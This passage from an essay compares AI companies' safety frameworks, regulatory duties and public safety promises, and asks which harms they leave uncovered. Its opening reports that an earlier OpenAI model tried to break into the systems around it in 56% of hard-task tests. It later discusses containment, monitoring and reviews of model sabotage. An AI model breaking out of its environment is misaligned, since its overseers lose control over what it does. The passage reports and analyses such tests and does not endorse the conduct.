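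OpenAI separately tested two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A criminal might use it for an attack, or it might attack something on its own. In one test, which used requests designed to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

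This is a good model for a joint decision. One company decided on one launch under one framework, but good results on misuse couldn't offset bad results on misalignment, as they could have if the results had been averaged.

The episode also exposed a gap in the rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level, but OpenAI hadn't yet specified any. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and the large run restarted on 28 August.

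Outsiders can't easily judge whether this satisfied the rule, because OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it. Still, the delays show that a written threshold can slow a company down. Concerns about bias could not have caused comparable delays in this way, because OpenAI has not promised to stop at any level of bias.

OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) calls it the company's "main security document", although it also contains rules on misalignment, which shows how loosely people use these words. OpenAI wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as at release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, goes further and argues that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any major frontier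 training run.

These plans would tie security and alignment more closely together, which makes sense because the Hugging Face incident involved both. The outline of OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, takes the same approach, with headings for containing models during research, testing alignment during internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. Societal impact has no heading of its own. If every training run needs a safety case, security and alignment staff will have a say much earlier, but staff who study bias may gain nothing.

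### What regulators ask for

OpenAI wrote its second framework to satisfy California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU code requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its "Safety & Security Framework", so the EU also puts safety and security under one label. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to these legal obligations.

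The duties OpenAI describes are mostly procedural. It has to assess catastrophic and "systemic" risks, protect its models against theft, and write a report on the results for each model the rules cover. For its most capable models in the EU, it will consider every six months whether that report needs an update. It will also report certain incidents to the authorities and review the whole framework at least once a year. If it finds it hasn't followed the EU code, it will write a plan to fix this.

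OpenAI treats safety and security as separate jobs despite the joint label. The framework covers dangerous abilities in one part and the protection of weights, training data and customers' data in another. OpenAI also has separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. This separation has a drawback, as the Hugging Face incident showed, because some incidents belong in both plans.

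OpenAI is clear about which company answers to which regulator. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for following the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for following the EU code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risks for EU purposes. This gives regulators a legal entity to hold responsible, but it is less useful to an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw and urgently needs to know whom to call.

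Individual officials appear only in the rules for changing the framework. The heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel can all propose updates, as can the Safety Advisory Group and top executives. So each specialism has someone who can propose changes, even under a joint label, but that right is much weaker than responsibility for a harm. None of these titles suggests a focus on bias, jobs or users' wellbeing.

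Such lists also go out of date quickly. Two months after OpenAI published this one, it divided the work of its head of Preparedness among several people. A framework that assigned each harm to a named position would need an update after every reorganisation. That would be a nuisance for the company, but it would force someone to check that every harm was still assigned to somebody.

OpenAI doesn't state in this framework how many people or how much money each risk gets. Anthropic has a partial substitute for such figures in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It promises to grade its own progress on these goals. Anthropic says the list should help with work that would otherwise be hard to prioritise because it needs several departments and can conflict with commercial aims.

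Separate goals make it easier to notice when one area crowds out another. If Anthropic met all its security goals for a year and missed all its alignment goals, readers could ask why. They couldn't make this comparison for societal impact, which isn't one of the four headings. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic can change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is struggling to meet it.

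Anthropic and OpenAI keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main frameworks, while Google DeepMind apparently has only one framework. The GovAI researcher tentatively prefers the single document and thinks the separation was unnecessary. With two documents, the lawyers may maintain one while the researchers follow the other. A harm that appears only in the legal version, as manipulation does at OpenAI, could then be handled only as paperwork.

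Anthropic wants the separation so that its policy stays focused on the worst risks and doesn't grow to cover every legal obligation. This is the old argument for a narrow label, and it is reasonable as long as someone is responsible for what the policy leaves out. A single document is also risky, because a company may remove whatever the law doesn't require.

### Public promises and private harms

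Companies also make much broader promises than those in their frameworks. The best known is OpenAI's mission statement, which it must report to the US tax authorities. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions. From 2016 to 2021, OpenAI said it wanted to help build, and later to develop and deploy, "safe AI technology". In its filings for 2022 and 2023, it said it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it said only that it wants artificial general intelligence to benefit all of humanity.

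Gioino writes that every earlier filing had the word "safely", but her list shows that the older ones had only "safe". The latest version has neither word. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the removal, thinks it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. He also sees the removal as a sign that profit now comes first. OpenAI replied that its goal of benefiting humanity had not changed, although the wording had.

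The word "safely" never specified which harms the board should prevent, how much it should spend on them or when it should stop a release. A director could have sincerely believed in it and thought only about bioweapons, or only about children. Ebrahim is right that critics have less to quote without the word, but the frameworks are probably more useful for holding directors to account, at least for the harms they cover.

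For other harms, people may have to go to court. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged negligence, wrongful death and assisted suicide, according to Gioino. A single death is far below the threshold in either OpenAI framework, which is thousands of deaths in one and more than 50 in the other, so OpenAI could follow both fully and still face all of these lawsuits.

A company takes a risk when it uses "safety" for everything. OpenAI says both in its framework for regulators and on its public safety page that it builds "for safety at every step". An expert may understand that the framework is about catastrophes, but a parent who reads the same phrase will reasonably think it covers a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about suicide. If the product then harms the teenager, the company's good record on bioweapons doesn't excuse that harm.

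A narrower claim is easier to check. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to estimate how much danger remains from each threat after its safeguards, then explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It plans to make outside review of these reports a normal practice. For now, it requires outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review, which may stay private, or when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that the public can't judge it.

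Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold what it did from the public. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims.

An outside reviewer can check a claim such as "our models are unlikely to sabotage our research", because evidence could count against it. The reviewer might find that the tests were too easy, or that the monitoring missed half of the company's computers. To check the claim that Anthropic's AI is "safe", a reviewer would first have to decide whether "safe" covers the effects on a copywriter's income. But Anthropic's reviewers assess only the catastrophic risks in the report, so for now its findings on jobs and bias don't get the same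 scrutiny.
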